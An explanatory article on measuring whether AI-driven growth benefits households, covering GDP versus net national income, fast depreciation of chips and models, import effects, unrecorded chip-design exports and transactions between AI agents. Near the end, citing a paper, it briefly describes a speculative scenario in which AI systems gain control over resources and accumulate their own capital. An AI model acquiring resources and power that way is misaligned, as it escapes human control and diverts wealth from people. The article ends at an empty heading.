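# How to measure whether AI-driven growth benefits people or only raises output

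## What GDP counts and what it leaves open

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Governments use it to guide policy. Artificial intelligence gives a new reason to doubt that GDP growth means life is getting better, as many people assume. If machines take over a large part of the work, output could grow much faster while most people see little of the gain. Or people could gain a good deal from free services that GDP barely counts. Telling these cases apart means starting from GDP and working down to what households receive and consume.

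The people who compile national accounts routinely warn against reading GDP as a measure of welfare. Simon Kuznets, whose 1934 report to Congress laid the groundwork for the US accounts, wrote in it that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from its national income (quoted in Johnston, *Beyond GDP*, 2026). In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP writes that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic", because much faster productivity growth could come with mass unemployment. The group cites the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised average incomes but brought decades of stagnant living standards for many.

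### One total, three ways to reach it

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up spending, incomes, or the value that each producer adds. As a simple example, suppose a rubber maker sells rubber to a tire plant for $100, the tire plant sells tires to a carmaker for $500, and the carmaker sells the finished car to a family for $20,000. Suppose also that nobody in this chain buys anything else.

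The spending approach counts only the final sale, so the car adds $20,000. For a whole country, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US accounts, writes the sum as C + I + G + X − M: household consumption, business investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports (BEA, 2025). Imports do not themselves lower GDP. Statisticians subtract them because the figures for retail sales and investment include foreign goods as well as domestic ones. If the family buys a foreign car for $20,000 that the dealer imported for $18,000, consumption rises by $20,000, imports rise by $18,000, and GDP rises by the $2,000 that the dealer added. Similarly, imported chips for a data center raise investment and imports by equal amounts, so buying them does not itself change GDP.

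The income approach divides the same $20,000 among the people who earned it. If the three firms pay $13,000 in wages and benefits, the remaining $7,000 goes to their owners, before any allowance for wear on the machines. In a real economy, part of the total also goes to taxes on production, less subsidies. This total, gross domestic income, equals GDP in principle, but the two draw on different data and differ a little, and BEA also publishes their average. BEA's first estimate of GDP comes out about 30 days after the quarter ends and is based on spending alone, while the income figures typically come with the second estimate. The headline growth rate therefore appears before anyone knows how the growth was split between wages and profits.

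Value added is a producer's output minus its intermediate inputs, the goods and services it uses up in production. The rubber maker adds $100, the tire plant $400 and the carmaker $19,500, which again totals $20,000. Adding up all sales instead would give $20,600, because it counts the tire plant's work twice and the rubber maker's three times. In 2012, US gross output, the total before subtracting intermediate inputs, was $29.2 trillion, while GDP was $16.3 trillion. Companies that trade AI services with each other can raise gross output without producing anything more for final buyers.

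### Final, real and net

Whether a purchase counts as final depends on who buys it and how long it lasts. The *Introduction* to the United Nations' 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), the rulebook that most countries follow, sets the cutoff for producers at roughly a year. Anything a firm uses up sooner is an intermediate input, while anything it uses for longer is investment and enters GDP in full at the time of purchase. A family's AI subscription is final consumption, but the same subscription at a law firm is an intermediate input, which reaches GDP only as part of what the firm's clients pay. The servers that run the model are investment.

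Statisticians sometimes change what GDP counts. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis began treating software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013, and both changes raised measured GDP without any increase in production. Much of what an AI company spends on building a model falls into these two categories.

Nominal GDP values output at current prices. Real GDP removes price changes using a price index, or deflator. If a car sells for $20,000 this year and an identical one sells for $21,000 next year, nominal output is up 5% and real output is unchanged. If the car is also better, BEA treats the improvement as extra quantity, so its estimates of quality affect real growth. The choice of index also matters. One index covers the prices of what the country produces and another covers the prices of what households buy. The two can diverge, for instance when an economy produces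 ever cheaper computing power while rents rise. Questions about living standards require some correction for price changes. *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, another SNA chapter from the United Nations, warns that changes in nominal terms do not even approximate changes in well-being.

GDP is also gross, so it includes the output needed just to replace machines, buildings and software that wore out or became obsolete. Subtracting this depreciation gives net domestic product, which BEA describes as the output available for consumption or for adding to the nation's wealth. If the carmaker's robots lose $2,000 in value while building the car, the net figure is $18,000. Depreciation is hard to estimate, so statistical offices long gave net figures a lower status or did not compile them. The United Nations now calls them "conceptually superior"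 and encourages countries to publish them next to GDP.

Finally, GDP measures production where it takes place, regardless of who owns the plant. All the output of a Japanese-owned car factory in the United States counts toward US GDP, although the part that pays its Japanese owners is not income for US residents. Net national income corrects for both depreciation and ownership. It is GDP minus depreciation, plus income that residents earn abroad, minus income that the country pays to foreigners.

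### Transformative AI

These distinctions existed long before AI, and the gaps between the measures tend to move slowly in ordinary years. Transformative AI could make them move faster. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an early draft of a research program, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal add that the change would take far less time than those revolutions did. They also list numerical thresholds, including growth in real output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the average of the industrial age.

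The later version of the definition, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), sets a lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it requires AI to make total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) grow at least three to five times as fast. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the term much more strictly, for AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, so that human labor could be automated completely.

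The looser sense is enough for measurement, because output and pay can diverge well before machines do everything. It covers AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by raising productivity growth several times over. None of the growth thresholds includes household incomes or consumption, so an economy could pass any of them while most households saw no gain in either.

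### What "people benefit" could mean

In the least demanding sense, people benefit if their absolute living standard rises, meaning that households can consume more than before at the prices they face. The comparison should be with what they would have had without AI. Nobody can observe that, so analysts compare with an earlier year or trend instead, and they attribute to AI other changes that happened in the meantime.

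A harder test is whether workers keep a steady share of the gains, so that their pay doubles if output doubles. The case against this test is that a smaller share of a much larger total can still be a big improvement. A worker whose share of income halves while the total triples ends up 50% better off. The case for it is partly about power. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP argues that concentrated wealth has become concentrated power, which weakens the voice of ordinary people, and a rise in their consumption does not undo that. Anyone who uses this test also has to specify which total the share is measured against, because pay can hold steady as a fraction of net national income while it falls as a fraction of GDP.

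Both tests can hide a bad result for particular people, because a few very high salaries will raise average pay. The third meaning is therefore gains for a named group, such as the poorer half of households. One indicator for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals tracks growth in income or spending per person among the bottom 40%. Johnston points out that relatively few countries have data for it, and he prefers the ratio between the incomes of the top half and the bottom half, which he puts at 6.7 in the United States and 4.0 in France. This ratio needs an absolute figure alongside it, because it can improve in a year when everyone gets poorer.

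The choice between these meanings depends on values, and better data will not settle it. Data can show which of the three tests an economy passes. All three concern material living standards, but people also care about health, leisure and much else that income does not measure.

### Why output and benefit can part

Part of GDP never becomes income that residents can keep. Some of it replaces worn-out or obsolete equipment, and a country whose growth depends on short-lived assets has to set aside more for this every year. Some belongs to foreign owners, though national accounts do not always show accurately how much. The UN expert group notes that multinational companies shift intangible assets and profits between jurisdictions, so inputs can count in one country while the revenue appears in another.

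Another part of output goes back into the AI industry. AI companies buy chips, chip makers buy design software, and data center operators put up more buildings. Purchases of long-lived equipment count in GDP whether or not households consume more. Investment is how consumption grows later, so this spending is not in itself wasteful. But Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, expects AI systems and robots to be reproducible without limit, so that machines can keep building the capacity to make more machines. In such an economy, the return to households could be repeatedly delayed while GDP grew strongly.

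The income that does reach residents may go to only a few of them. Each person can sell only their own labor, whereas capital can and does accumulate in a few hands. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* concludes from this that automation will by default increase inequality as income moves from labor to capital. In scenarios with transformative AI modeled by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, output grows more than tenfold within 20 years and wages collapse after an initial rise. With gradual automation of the kind seen in past decades, both grow modestly. The collapse depends on the assumption that machines come to substitute for human labor in all kinds of work, which economists dispute. National income also excludes capital gains, so it will miss much of the benefit to shareholders if AI enriches them mainly through higher share prices.

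When a service has no price, GDP can instead understate how much people gain. A household that replaces its paid tax adviser with a free chatbot may get the same help, but GDP falls by the adviser's fee. Statisticians do estimate a value for some things that nobody buys. The largest of these in the US accounts is the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants. Statisticians leave out most other things that nobody buys, including the cooking, cleaning and care that members of a household do for each other. The practical reason, according to the United Nations, is that counting such work would make everybody who does it self-employed, so unemployment would become almost impossible by definition.

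### An example economy

The table shows a small invented economy that makes these differences easier to see. It has ten households of equal size and no government, and its figures are in constant prices, so inflation doesn't affect them. Between year 0 and year 5, its firms build up a large AI industry, partly with foreign money.

| | Year 0 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Household consumption | 780 | 860 |
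| Gross investment | 220 | 540 |
| Depreciation | 160 | 340 |
| Income paid abroad | 0 | 60 |
| Workers' pay | 540 | 570 |

Exports equal imports, so consumption and investment add up to GDP in both years. The foreign owners reinvest the 60 they earn in year 5. Workers' pay includes benefits. The richest of the ten households receives 25% of all pay and 70% of residents' capital income in both years.

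GDP grows by 40% in five years, from 1,000 to 1,400, or about 7% a year. That is very fast for a rich country but far below the threshold of 30% a year, which would have taken GDP to about 3,700. Of the additional 400 in yearly output, 320 goes to investment and 80 to household consumption. Workers' pay rises by 30.

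## Subtracting depreciation and income paid abroad

In year 5 the example economy produces 1,400. Subtracting depreciation and income paid abroad leaves 1,000 that its residents can keep.

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,400 | 40% |
| Depreciation | −160 | −340 | |
| Net domestic product | 840 | 1,060 | 26% |
| Income paid abroad | 0 | −60 | |
| Net national income | 840 | 1,000 | 19% |

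Depreciation more than doubles because the AI industry uses equipment and software that lose value quickly. This increase takes up 180 of the additional 400 in yearly output, and foreign owners receive another 60, which leaves 160 for residents. The residents own nothing abroad, so there is no foreign income to add.

Net national income is roughly the most that residents could consume in a year without running down what they own. In year 5 they consume 860 and save 140. Their saving and the 60 that foreign owners reinvest pay for 200 of net investment, which equals gross investment of 540 minus depreciation of 340. The same check on real data helps to catch a missing flow, although real accounts never balance exactly. Half of the residents' gain of 160 goes to household consumption, and the other half is extra saving, which will benefit them only if the new capital turns out to be useful.

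Statisticians have long accepted the argument for net figures. The 2008 edition of the SNA, as quoted in a United Nations guidance note, says that depreciation "is not newly created value" and that domestic product should therefore, in theory, be net. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023), the 2025 edition makes growth in the volume of net domestic product the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth". Net domestic product will also subtract the depletion of natural resources, so a country that powers its data centers with its own gas will have to subtract the value of the gas it uses up.

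*Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7* (Harper and Bese Goksu, 2025) gives 2029–2030 as the target for countries to adopt the new rules. Analysts of the US economy don't have to wait, because BEA already publishes net product and national income.

### Chips and models lose value fast

National accountants rarely observe what a used asset is worth, so they assume a service life and a pattern of decline. The 2025 SNA makes geometric depreciation the default, in which an asset loses the same percentage of its remaining value every year. For software, which under the new rules includes AI systems, US accountants assume lives of three to five years. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the corresponding rates at 33% to 55% a year. After three years, software that cost 100 is worth 30 at the lower rate and 9 at the higher one.

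The depreciation rate determines how soon depreciation catches up with investment. If a company spends 100 every year on equipment that loses a third of its remaining value annually, depreciation is 33 in the second year, 56 in the third and 80 in the fifth, and it keeps approaching 100. Eventually, almost all the spending replaces lost value and net investment is close to zero, but the full 100 still counts in GDP each year.

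When investment grows quickly, depreciation lags behind it. If investment grows at a rate *g* and assets lose a share *d* of their value each year, depreciation settles at *d* / (*g* + *d*) of current investment. With *d* at one third and investment growing 40% a year, that is only 45%. When investment stops growing, depreciation keeps rising for several years, and net product grows more slowly than GDP or even falls. An analyst who looks at net figures only during the boom will therefore underestimate the gap between GDP and net product.

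The amounts are large enough to matter for a whole country. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the planned US data center expansion would need investment averaging about 3.6% of GDP a year over 2025–2032. IT equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus. If that share holds for the whole program, about 2.4% of GDP a year would go into assets that last a few years.

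Investors and the companies publicly disagree about how long accelerators (the specialized chips that run AI) stay useful. The companies write them off over five or six years. The investment firm Research Affiliates calculated in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* that if chips earn most of their return in the first three years, the $650 billion of gross AI investment projected for 2026 adds only about $215 billion to the capital stock. The gap between gross and net investment was wide even under the firm's most optimistic assumption.

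*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* is the first paper to estimate the depreciation of trained models. It measures how fast the rental value of a particular model version falls as it ages, and attributes the fall to competition from better models. A model can work as well as it did at release and still lose most of its price when a better one comes out. This makes the subtraction harder to interpret than it is for a robot that wears out. Depreciation should still be subtracted from income, because the developer has to keep spending to earn the same revenue, but the better model that lowered the old one's price may also leave users better off. The paper also finds that, with firms' strategies held fixed, the race between developers leads to too little investment, so rapid depreciation alone is not a sign of waste. How much lasting capital the spending creates depends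 on how much of it goes into individual versions, which no developer discloses.

Depreciation also covers only expected losses of value. If a breakthrough suddenly made a generation of chips worthless, accountants would record the loss in a separate account for changes in assets, as they do with destruction from natural disasters. They would never subtract it from national income.

For these reasons, it is worth calculating net income under more than one service life. If depreciation in year 5 of the example were 400 instead of 340, and the whole difference reduced residents' income, net national income would be 940 and its growth would be 12% instead of 19%. GDP would be unchanged.

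### Imported equipment

The AI boom also adds less to GDP itself than the spending suggests, because much of the equipment is imported. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates how much less, using the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy. Spending on data centers and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP.

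Furman assumes that 75% of this extra spending goes on imports. The share is close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only about 10% for construction. About 1 of the 1.3 percentage points therefore cancels out of GDP. The remainder is close to the model's estimate that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3% compared with a world without the boom. That is the total effect since mid-2024, not a yearly rate.

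The rise in share prices that accompanied the buildout added about as much to GDP as the buildout itself, because richer shareholders spend more. Together they raised GDP by about 0.6%. Data center spending is on course to reach 1.6% of GDP above trend by the end of 2026. If it stays there, Furman expects the buildout's own contribution to level off at about 0.45% by the end of 2028.

Furman warns that this is one model and that it leaves out any productivity gains. In *What If?*, the page that documents the simulations, he adds that the model tends to produce small responses, partly because economists estimated it on data from calmer times. Leaving out productivity has probably made little difference so far, since Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity growth.

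Similarly, Goldman Sachs's chief economist put AI's boost to the US economy in 2025 at basically zero, Tom's Hardware reported.

Imported chips can be useful to the country that buys them even if the purchase has little effect on GDP. The services they produce count in GDP in later years, and their depreciation is subtracted to get net product. Chips that earn less than they lose in value will lower net product, even though buying them never raised GDP.

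### The missing income from chip design

Furman uses the import figures without adjusting them. The research organization Epoch AI argues in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) that much of the value the United States records as foreign in these imports is American. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is an American company but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, then sells the finished chips to foreign companies that build them into servers. American data center owners then buy the servers.

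In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The data center then pays $50,000 for the chip as part of a server. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, the contractors $10,000, and the server maker $10,000.

| Per chip | With Nvidia's part recorded | As recorded now |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the US data center | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
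| Exports (Nvidia's value added) | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on US GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

The import price includes Nvidia's $30,000, so subtracting that price is correct only if the $30,000 also appears as an export. Epoch AI checked the export categories where it could appear. Goods export statistics rely on customs records, which don't include the chips because they are already abroad when Nvidia sells them. Intellectual property exports cover licenses and sales of designs, but TSMC pays Nvidia nothing for the design. Merchanting covers goods that a company buys and resells abroad in the same condition, but Nvidia's chips are packaged in between. Taiwan follows international rules and leaves Nvidia's margin out of its own GDP, so the income is missing from world GDP as well.

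Apple also has its phones made abroad, but most of its contribution is still counted in US GDP. It imports phones at the price it pays the manufacturer and adds its margin in the United States. When it sells in other countries, its foreign affiliates usually send the margin home as a recorded payment for intellectual property.

The evidence for the gap is strong. BEA's manual excludes sales of this kind from exports, and when Epoch AI asked BEA to confirm the analysis, BEA replied that neither customs documents nor other sources contain the information it would need. The size of the gap is less certain because nobody can observe the missing transactions. Epoch AI instead uses the operating income that Nvidia books in the United States, and concludes that measured GDP growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points too low. Measured growth in the latest quarter at the time was 1.5%.

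That substitute could err in either direction. Some chips may enter the country priced at cost, which would make the estimate too high. Operating income leaves out what Nvidia spends in the United States on coordinating production, which would make it too low. As a rough check, Epoch AI had an AI agent go through 414 US industries. The agent attributed a gap of $140 billion to semiconductors and about $4 billion to everything else, though Epoch AI does not regard the second number as reliable. Epoch AI also warns that the error could approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028, but this claim is much weaker because it assumes that Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially.

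Correcting the figures would not make any household richer, because Nvidia's staff and shareholders already have the money, and gross domestic income already counts it. BEA removes the discrepancy between the spending and income totals before calculating national income, so national income includes Nvidia's profits too. An analyst who starts from GDP and subtracts, as in the example, will miss them. Comparing the two totals does not settle the question, because gross domestic income was 0.9% below GDP in the first quarter of 2026 even though it includes Nvidia's profits. It probably misses other income, such as what people hide from the tax authorities.

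Epoch AI's 0.3 points also can't be added to Furman's 0.3%, because the first is an error in yearly growth and the second is an effect on the level of GDP. In addition, Nvidia's missing income includes income from chips that end up in other countries' data centers. But Epoch AI's finding does mean that some of the income from the AI boom that appears to go abroad is earned in the United States.

Under the balance of payments manual that the IMF updated together with the SNA, countries should record such sales as exports of goods. BEA declined to adopt a similar rule from the previous edition, partly because it lacked data and partly after objections that the rule would count foreign factory work as American manufacturing. BEA took five years to put the last set of guidelines into practice.

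An earlier claim about missing GDP rests on a weaker argument. In September 2025, Goldman Sachs economists calculated that AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it not counted in the statistics. In Fortune's (2025) summary, they reasoned that a chip is an intermediate input until somebody sells a final product that contains it. But a server in a data center is a final product, so treating chips as inputs can delay when their value is counted without leaving it out of GDP.

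### Countries that buy AI from abroad

Most countries have no company like Nvidia and will buy much of their AI from foreign companies. These payments are for imports, so they are already subtracted when GDP is calculated and are not subtracted again to get national income. A country can therefore depend heavily on foreign AI even when its GDP and national income are nearly equal.

If households stop spending 100 on local tutors and spend it on a foreign AI service instead, consumption at current prices does not change, but GDP and national income both fall by 100 until the tutors find other work. Of the three figures, consumption best measures what households receive, but it can hold up for a time simply because the tutors are living off their savings. If a law firm replaces clerks who cost 50 with a foreign service that costs 30, its profit rises by 20 and GDP at first falls by 30. Once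 the clerks earn 50 elsewhere, GDP is 20 higher than before.

Real GDP does not count the gain from cheaper imports. If a country pays 50 a year for foreign AI services and the price halves, it can buy the same amount and have 25 left for other things. Its real GDP stays the same because its production has not changed, but its residents' real income is 25 higher. For this reason, the United Nations separates growth in the volume of GDP from growth in real income. A country with few suppliers to choose from can also lose real income if they raise their prices.

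The opposite happens when foreign companies produce AI services inside the country. Consider a foreign-owned data center that sells 100 of computing abroad each year. It pays 10 in local wages and 20 for electricity from a supplier whose costs are all local. Its chips and buildings lose 45 in value, and the remaining 25 is profit. If nothing else changes, GDP rises by 100, net domestic product by 55 and net national income by 30, plus any tax the government collects on the profit. *Gross* national income, which many countries publish more prominently, rises by 75 because it excludes the owners' profit but includes the 45 of depreciation, which also belongs to them.

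Ireland shows how large this distortion can become. In 2015, multinational companies moved valuable intellectual property there and Irish GDP rose by about a quarter, but the work done and income earned by residents did not rise nearly as much. Even gross national income was misleading, because it still included the depreciation of the relocated assets. Ireland's statistical office therefore created a modified measure, GNI*, which excludes that depreciation and some other items.

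AI services are easy to shift in the same way, since the most valuable part is software that a company can assign to any of its subsidiaries. Say a US company sells subscriptions worth 100 in Spain. The Spanish sales office spends 10 on local wages and pays a license fee of 90 to an Irish subsidiary, which in turn pays 30 to the US parent for computing. Spain's GDP rises by 10, Ireland's by 60 and that of the United States by 30. If the company sets the fee at 50 instead, the increases become 50, 20 and 30, though everyone does the same work. Net national income, before taxes on profit, is the same in both cases: 10 for Spain, nothing for Ireland and 90 for the United States. Flows through tax havens are already substantial. Epoch AI found that around 65% of a $45 billion rise in US exports of intellectual property between 2023 and 2025 came from havens such as Ireland, Switzerland and Luxembourg.

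The accuracy of national income also depends on how statisticians record foreign ownership. When a foreign investor holds at least 10% of a company's votes, they count its whole share of the profit as income paid abroad, even if the company reinvests it. For smaller shareholders, they count only the dividends. The United Nations now recommends estimating reinvested profit for all corporations, but only as supplementary information. Until countries produce these estimates, national income will be too high in a country whose AI companies have many small foreign shareholders and pay low dividends, and too low in the shareholders' countries. The example assumes the foreign owners are large investors. If they were small shareholders whose companies reinvested the same 60, the published net national income in year 5 would be 1,060 instead of 1,000, although residents would be no better off.

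## Treating transactions between AI systems

One worry about AI-driven growth is that the AI industry will produce mostly for itself. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own, can rent computing power, pay for another company's model and buy data without any person taking part. Most such purchases don't add to GDP, because the buyer's cost offsets the seller's revenue. The exception is purchases of machines, software and other long-lived assets, which count as investment.

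### Adding up a chain of sales

Suppose a computing company sells processing time to a model developer for 40. The developer sells access to its model for 60 to a company that runs agents, which sells finished tax returns to an app maker for 100. The app maker charges a household 120.

| Seller | Buyer | Sale | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing company | Model developer | 40 | 40 |
| Model developer | Agent company | 60 | 20 |
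| Agent company | App maker | 100 | 40 |
| App maker | Household | 120 | 20 |
| Total | | 320 | 120 |

Turnover is 320, but GDP is 120, assuming the computing company buys nothing from anyone. GDP excludes the three sales between firms because they are intermediate inputs. If the agent company split into ten companies that billed each other, turnover could run into the thousands and GDP would still be 120. GDP also doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent approves each purchase. The combined revenue of AI firms, or a count of payments between agents, is therefore a poor measure of how much they produce.

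Now suppose that the last firm uses the same inputs to make a server and sells it for 120 to an AI firm that will run it for several years. GDP is still 120, but all of it is investment and none is household consumption. The staff and owners of the four firms still earn 120 between them, which they can spend on other things. If the AI firm uses its server to produce another server for another AI firm, the second server also counts in full toward GDP. Only the resale of a used server cancels out, because the seller's investment falls by as much as the buyer's rises.

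The form of a contract can decide whether a purchase nets out of GDP, because something a firm uses for more than about a year counts as an asset. In the tax-return chain, suppose the agent company buys a copy of the model for 60 and uses it for three years, instead of paying for access. The 60 counts as investment, so GDP is 180 that year and 120 in each of the next two, when the company needs no new copy. The three-year total is 420, although the household has spent only 360, because GDP includes the 60 both when the agent company buys the copy and in the price of the tax returns. Subtracting depreciation of 20 a year brings the total back to 360.

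### Models and data as assets

A developer that trains a model usually keeps it, so there is no sale to record. Statisticians still treat the training as investment, because it is research and development or software.

*AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* (Strassner 2024) lists the changes that countries agreed on for the 2025 SNA. AI gets its own line under computer software, so that countries can separate it from other programs. Data also count as an asset, in a shared category with databases, if their owner uses them in production for more than a year. The output is the work of observing, recording and storing, not the events that the data describe.

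Statisticians value a model or dataset at its market price when a company buys it, and by adding up the costs when the company makes it for itself. Suppose a company pays its staff 10 to collect and label data for its own use. Under the old rules this was only an expense, which lowered profit. Under the new rules it is investment, so GDP and profit before depreciation are both 10 higher, although the company has done nothing different. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), BEA estimates that counting such data raises the contribution of information technology to US GDP growth by about a third over 2002–2024. Comparing years before and after the rule change requires revised figures for both.

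Valuing software at what it costs to make can also hide progress. If a company pays its programmers 100 to write a program for its own use, measured investment is 100. If agents write an equally good program for 5, measured investment is 5. The change in real investment depends on the price index used, and with an index based on programmers' wages it would be a fall of 95%. A failed training run, however, counts as investment equal to its full cost.

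### Firms that fund each other

AI companies often invest in their own customers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that Microsoft invested over $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 in the developer OpenAI, which runs its models on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon and Google have invested in another developer, Anthropic, which relies mainly on Amazon's data centers. Readers may reasonably suspect that this circular flow of money inflates GDP.

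Suppose a cloud company buys new shares in an AI developer for 100, and the developer spends the 100 on the cloud company's computing. The share purchase is a financial transaction and adds nothing to GDP. The computing can add to GDP, depending on how the developer uses it.

| What the computing is for | Cloud company's value added | Developer's value added | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving households that pay 130 | 100 | 30 | 130 |
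| Serving households that pay nothing | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Training a new model | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The cloud company reports revenue of 100 in all three cases. Free use adds nothing to GDP, even if it is valuable to the people who get it. Training adds 100 to GDP before any customer has paid, because the model counts as the developer's output and is valued at its cost. If the model proves useless, its depreciation will eventually remove the 100 from net product, but GDP will still include it. The suspicion is therefore justified for training, but developers rarely disclose how they divide their computing between training and serving customers, so investors cannot check how far it applies.

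Transactions between agents with the same owner are simpler to treat. National accounts record transactions between households, companies, governments and foreigners. An agent is none of these, so its earnings belong to its owner. If one company owned the whole tax-return chain, turnover would fall from 320 to 120 and GDP would not change. The prices its agents charge each other matter only when the transactions cross a border, because they can then move GDP from one country to another, as license fees do. Anything the agents make that the company keeps and uses for years counts as investment, valued at cost.

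### Weitzman's case for counting investment

Investment lets AI firms raise GDP without selling to households, but counting only consumption would make a country that saves look worse off than one that spends everything. *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy* (Weitzman, 1976) gives the best-known argument for including investment. Investment has value today because it lets people consume more later. If 100 of new capital yields 5 a year forever, after depreciation, and the interest rate is 5%, the additional consumption is worth exactly 100 now.

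*On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable* (Weitzman and Löfgren, 1997) restates the result that, under the assumptions of the theory, this year's net product equals the constant yearly consumption that would be worth as much today as all the consumption the economy will actually deliver. Net product is *Y* = *C* + *P* × *I*, where *C* is consumption, *I* is net investment and *P* is the price of investment goods relative to consumption goods. The result is then *Y* = *r* × *W*, where *W* is the value today of all future consumption, discounted at the interest rate *r*.

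If the theory held for the example economy, residents' prospects in year 5 would be as good as if they could consume 1,000, their net income that year, every year forever. In year 0, the equivalent figure would be 840.

This seems to conflict with Barro (2020), who argues in *Double-Counting of Investment* that national income overstates the consumption a country can sustain because it counts investment twice, once when firms make it and again when the new capital earns income, much like the model copy above. The two can be reconciled because Weitzman's equation is about a single date. One year's net product already represents all later consumption, so adding up net product over many years counts the same benefits repeatedly. Barro instead proposes "permanent income", which equals consumption in an economy that grows steadily.

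Weitzman's result also needs competitive markets, a constant interest rate and technology that does not improve by itself. Competition is doubtful for AI, since Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main parts of the hardware industry as oligopolies with high profit margins. Weitzman and Löfgren regard the assumption about technology as by far the most restrictive, and they calculate a correction for it. Net product has to rise by the fraction

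*n*(1 − *rk*) / (*r* − *n*),

where *n* is the yearly rate at which technology makes labor more effective and *k* is the ratio of capital, broadly defined, to net product. With *r* at 4%, *n* at 1.5% and *k* at 8, they get 41%. If *n* were 3% and nothing else changed, the correction would be 204%, and as *n* approaches 4% it has no limit. Interest rates would probably rise with faster growth, so these higher figures are not forecasts. They do mean that net product says little about the distant future when technology moves quickly. The formula also assumes that technology makes workers more effective, and AI that replaces them may not fit it at all.

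Falling equipment prices create a further problem. If AI firms spend 100 on chips every year and the price of a chip halves, real investment doubles and real GDP rises. *Productivity versus welfare* (2002), a Bank of England working paper, recommends dividing net domestic product at current prices by the price index for consumption. Measured this way, the chips are still worth 100 of consumption. According to the paper, this is the right measure of welfare when investment shifts to short-lived assets, while GDP is still the right measure of output. Many countries already publish the figures needed to calculate the welfare measure.

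### When machines keep reinvesting

Investment counts as future consumption only if that consumption eventually happens. Mathematically, this requires the discounted value of the capital stock to shrink toward zero over time.

Suppose companies own machines worth 1,000 that earn 5% a year after depreciation, and they use all the earnings to build more machines. After 50 years the machines are worth about 11,500 and net product is about 570 a year, but no household has consumed anything. Discounted to today at 5%, the machines are still worth 1,000. If this goes on forever, Weitzman's equation fails, because net product is positive every year while the consumption it is supposed to represent is zero.

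Delaying consumption doesn't by itself make an investment worth less. If the owners stop reinvesting after 50 years and consume the 570 a year, that consumption is worth 1,000 today, as much as they put in. GDP for the first 50 years would be the same if they never stopped reinvesting. Somebody who died in year 40 would receive nothing in either case, but the theory doesn't count this because it adds up consumption regardless of who gets it or when they live.

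*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models one condition under which an economy of this kind could sustain itself. In the model, production uses physical capital, human labor and "artificial labour", which does tasks that would otherwise need people but which its owners can copy and accumulate like capital. The economy reaches breakaway when savings from capital and artificial labor income can keep investment going without any saving by workers.

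The example economy could finance its investment without workers' savings. If workers spend all of their 570 in pay in year 5, owners finance the entire 200 of net investment, with 140 coming from residents and 60 from abroad. This was also possible in year 0, when net investment was 60 and owners earned 300, so being able to do it in a given year is not unusual. The paper's condition concerns whether owners can keep financing the machines this way, and does not determine who will buy what the machines make.

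*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a more extreme outcome. If AI systems gained control over resources but respected human property, they could accumulate their own capital alongside people. Growth would speed up, but the AI systems would hold a growing share of the economy while the human side stagnated, possibly with fairly low inequality among people. National accounts have no category for machines that own things. Unless the rules changed, statisticians would probably record the machines' gains as profits of companies that people own on paper, and national income would include money that no person could spend. This scenario is speculative, but it gives a practical test for more ordinary cases, which is whether the owners can make the companies pay out their profits.

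In the example, AI firms' purchases make up 300 of the 540 in gross investment in year 5. If they bought almost nothing in year 0, GDP without their purchases grew from 1,000 to 1,100, or 10%, about as fast as household consumption. It is uncertain how much future consumption the 300 represents. If AI assets account for the whole increase in depreciation, 180 of the 300 only replaces lost value and 120 is new capital. At a 5% return, the new capital would add 6 a year to income.

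The return could be higher if AI firms sell a lot to other buyers. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that, at current prices and rates of use, services from new US data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. The estimate covers sales to final users at home and abroad and depends on future demand, which they call uncertain.

### Testing the "ghost GDP" claim

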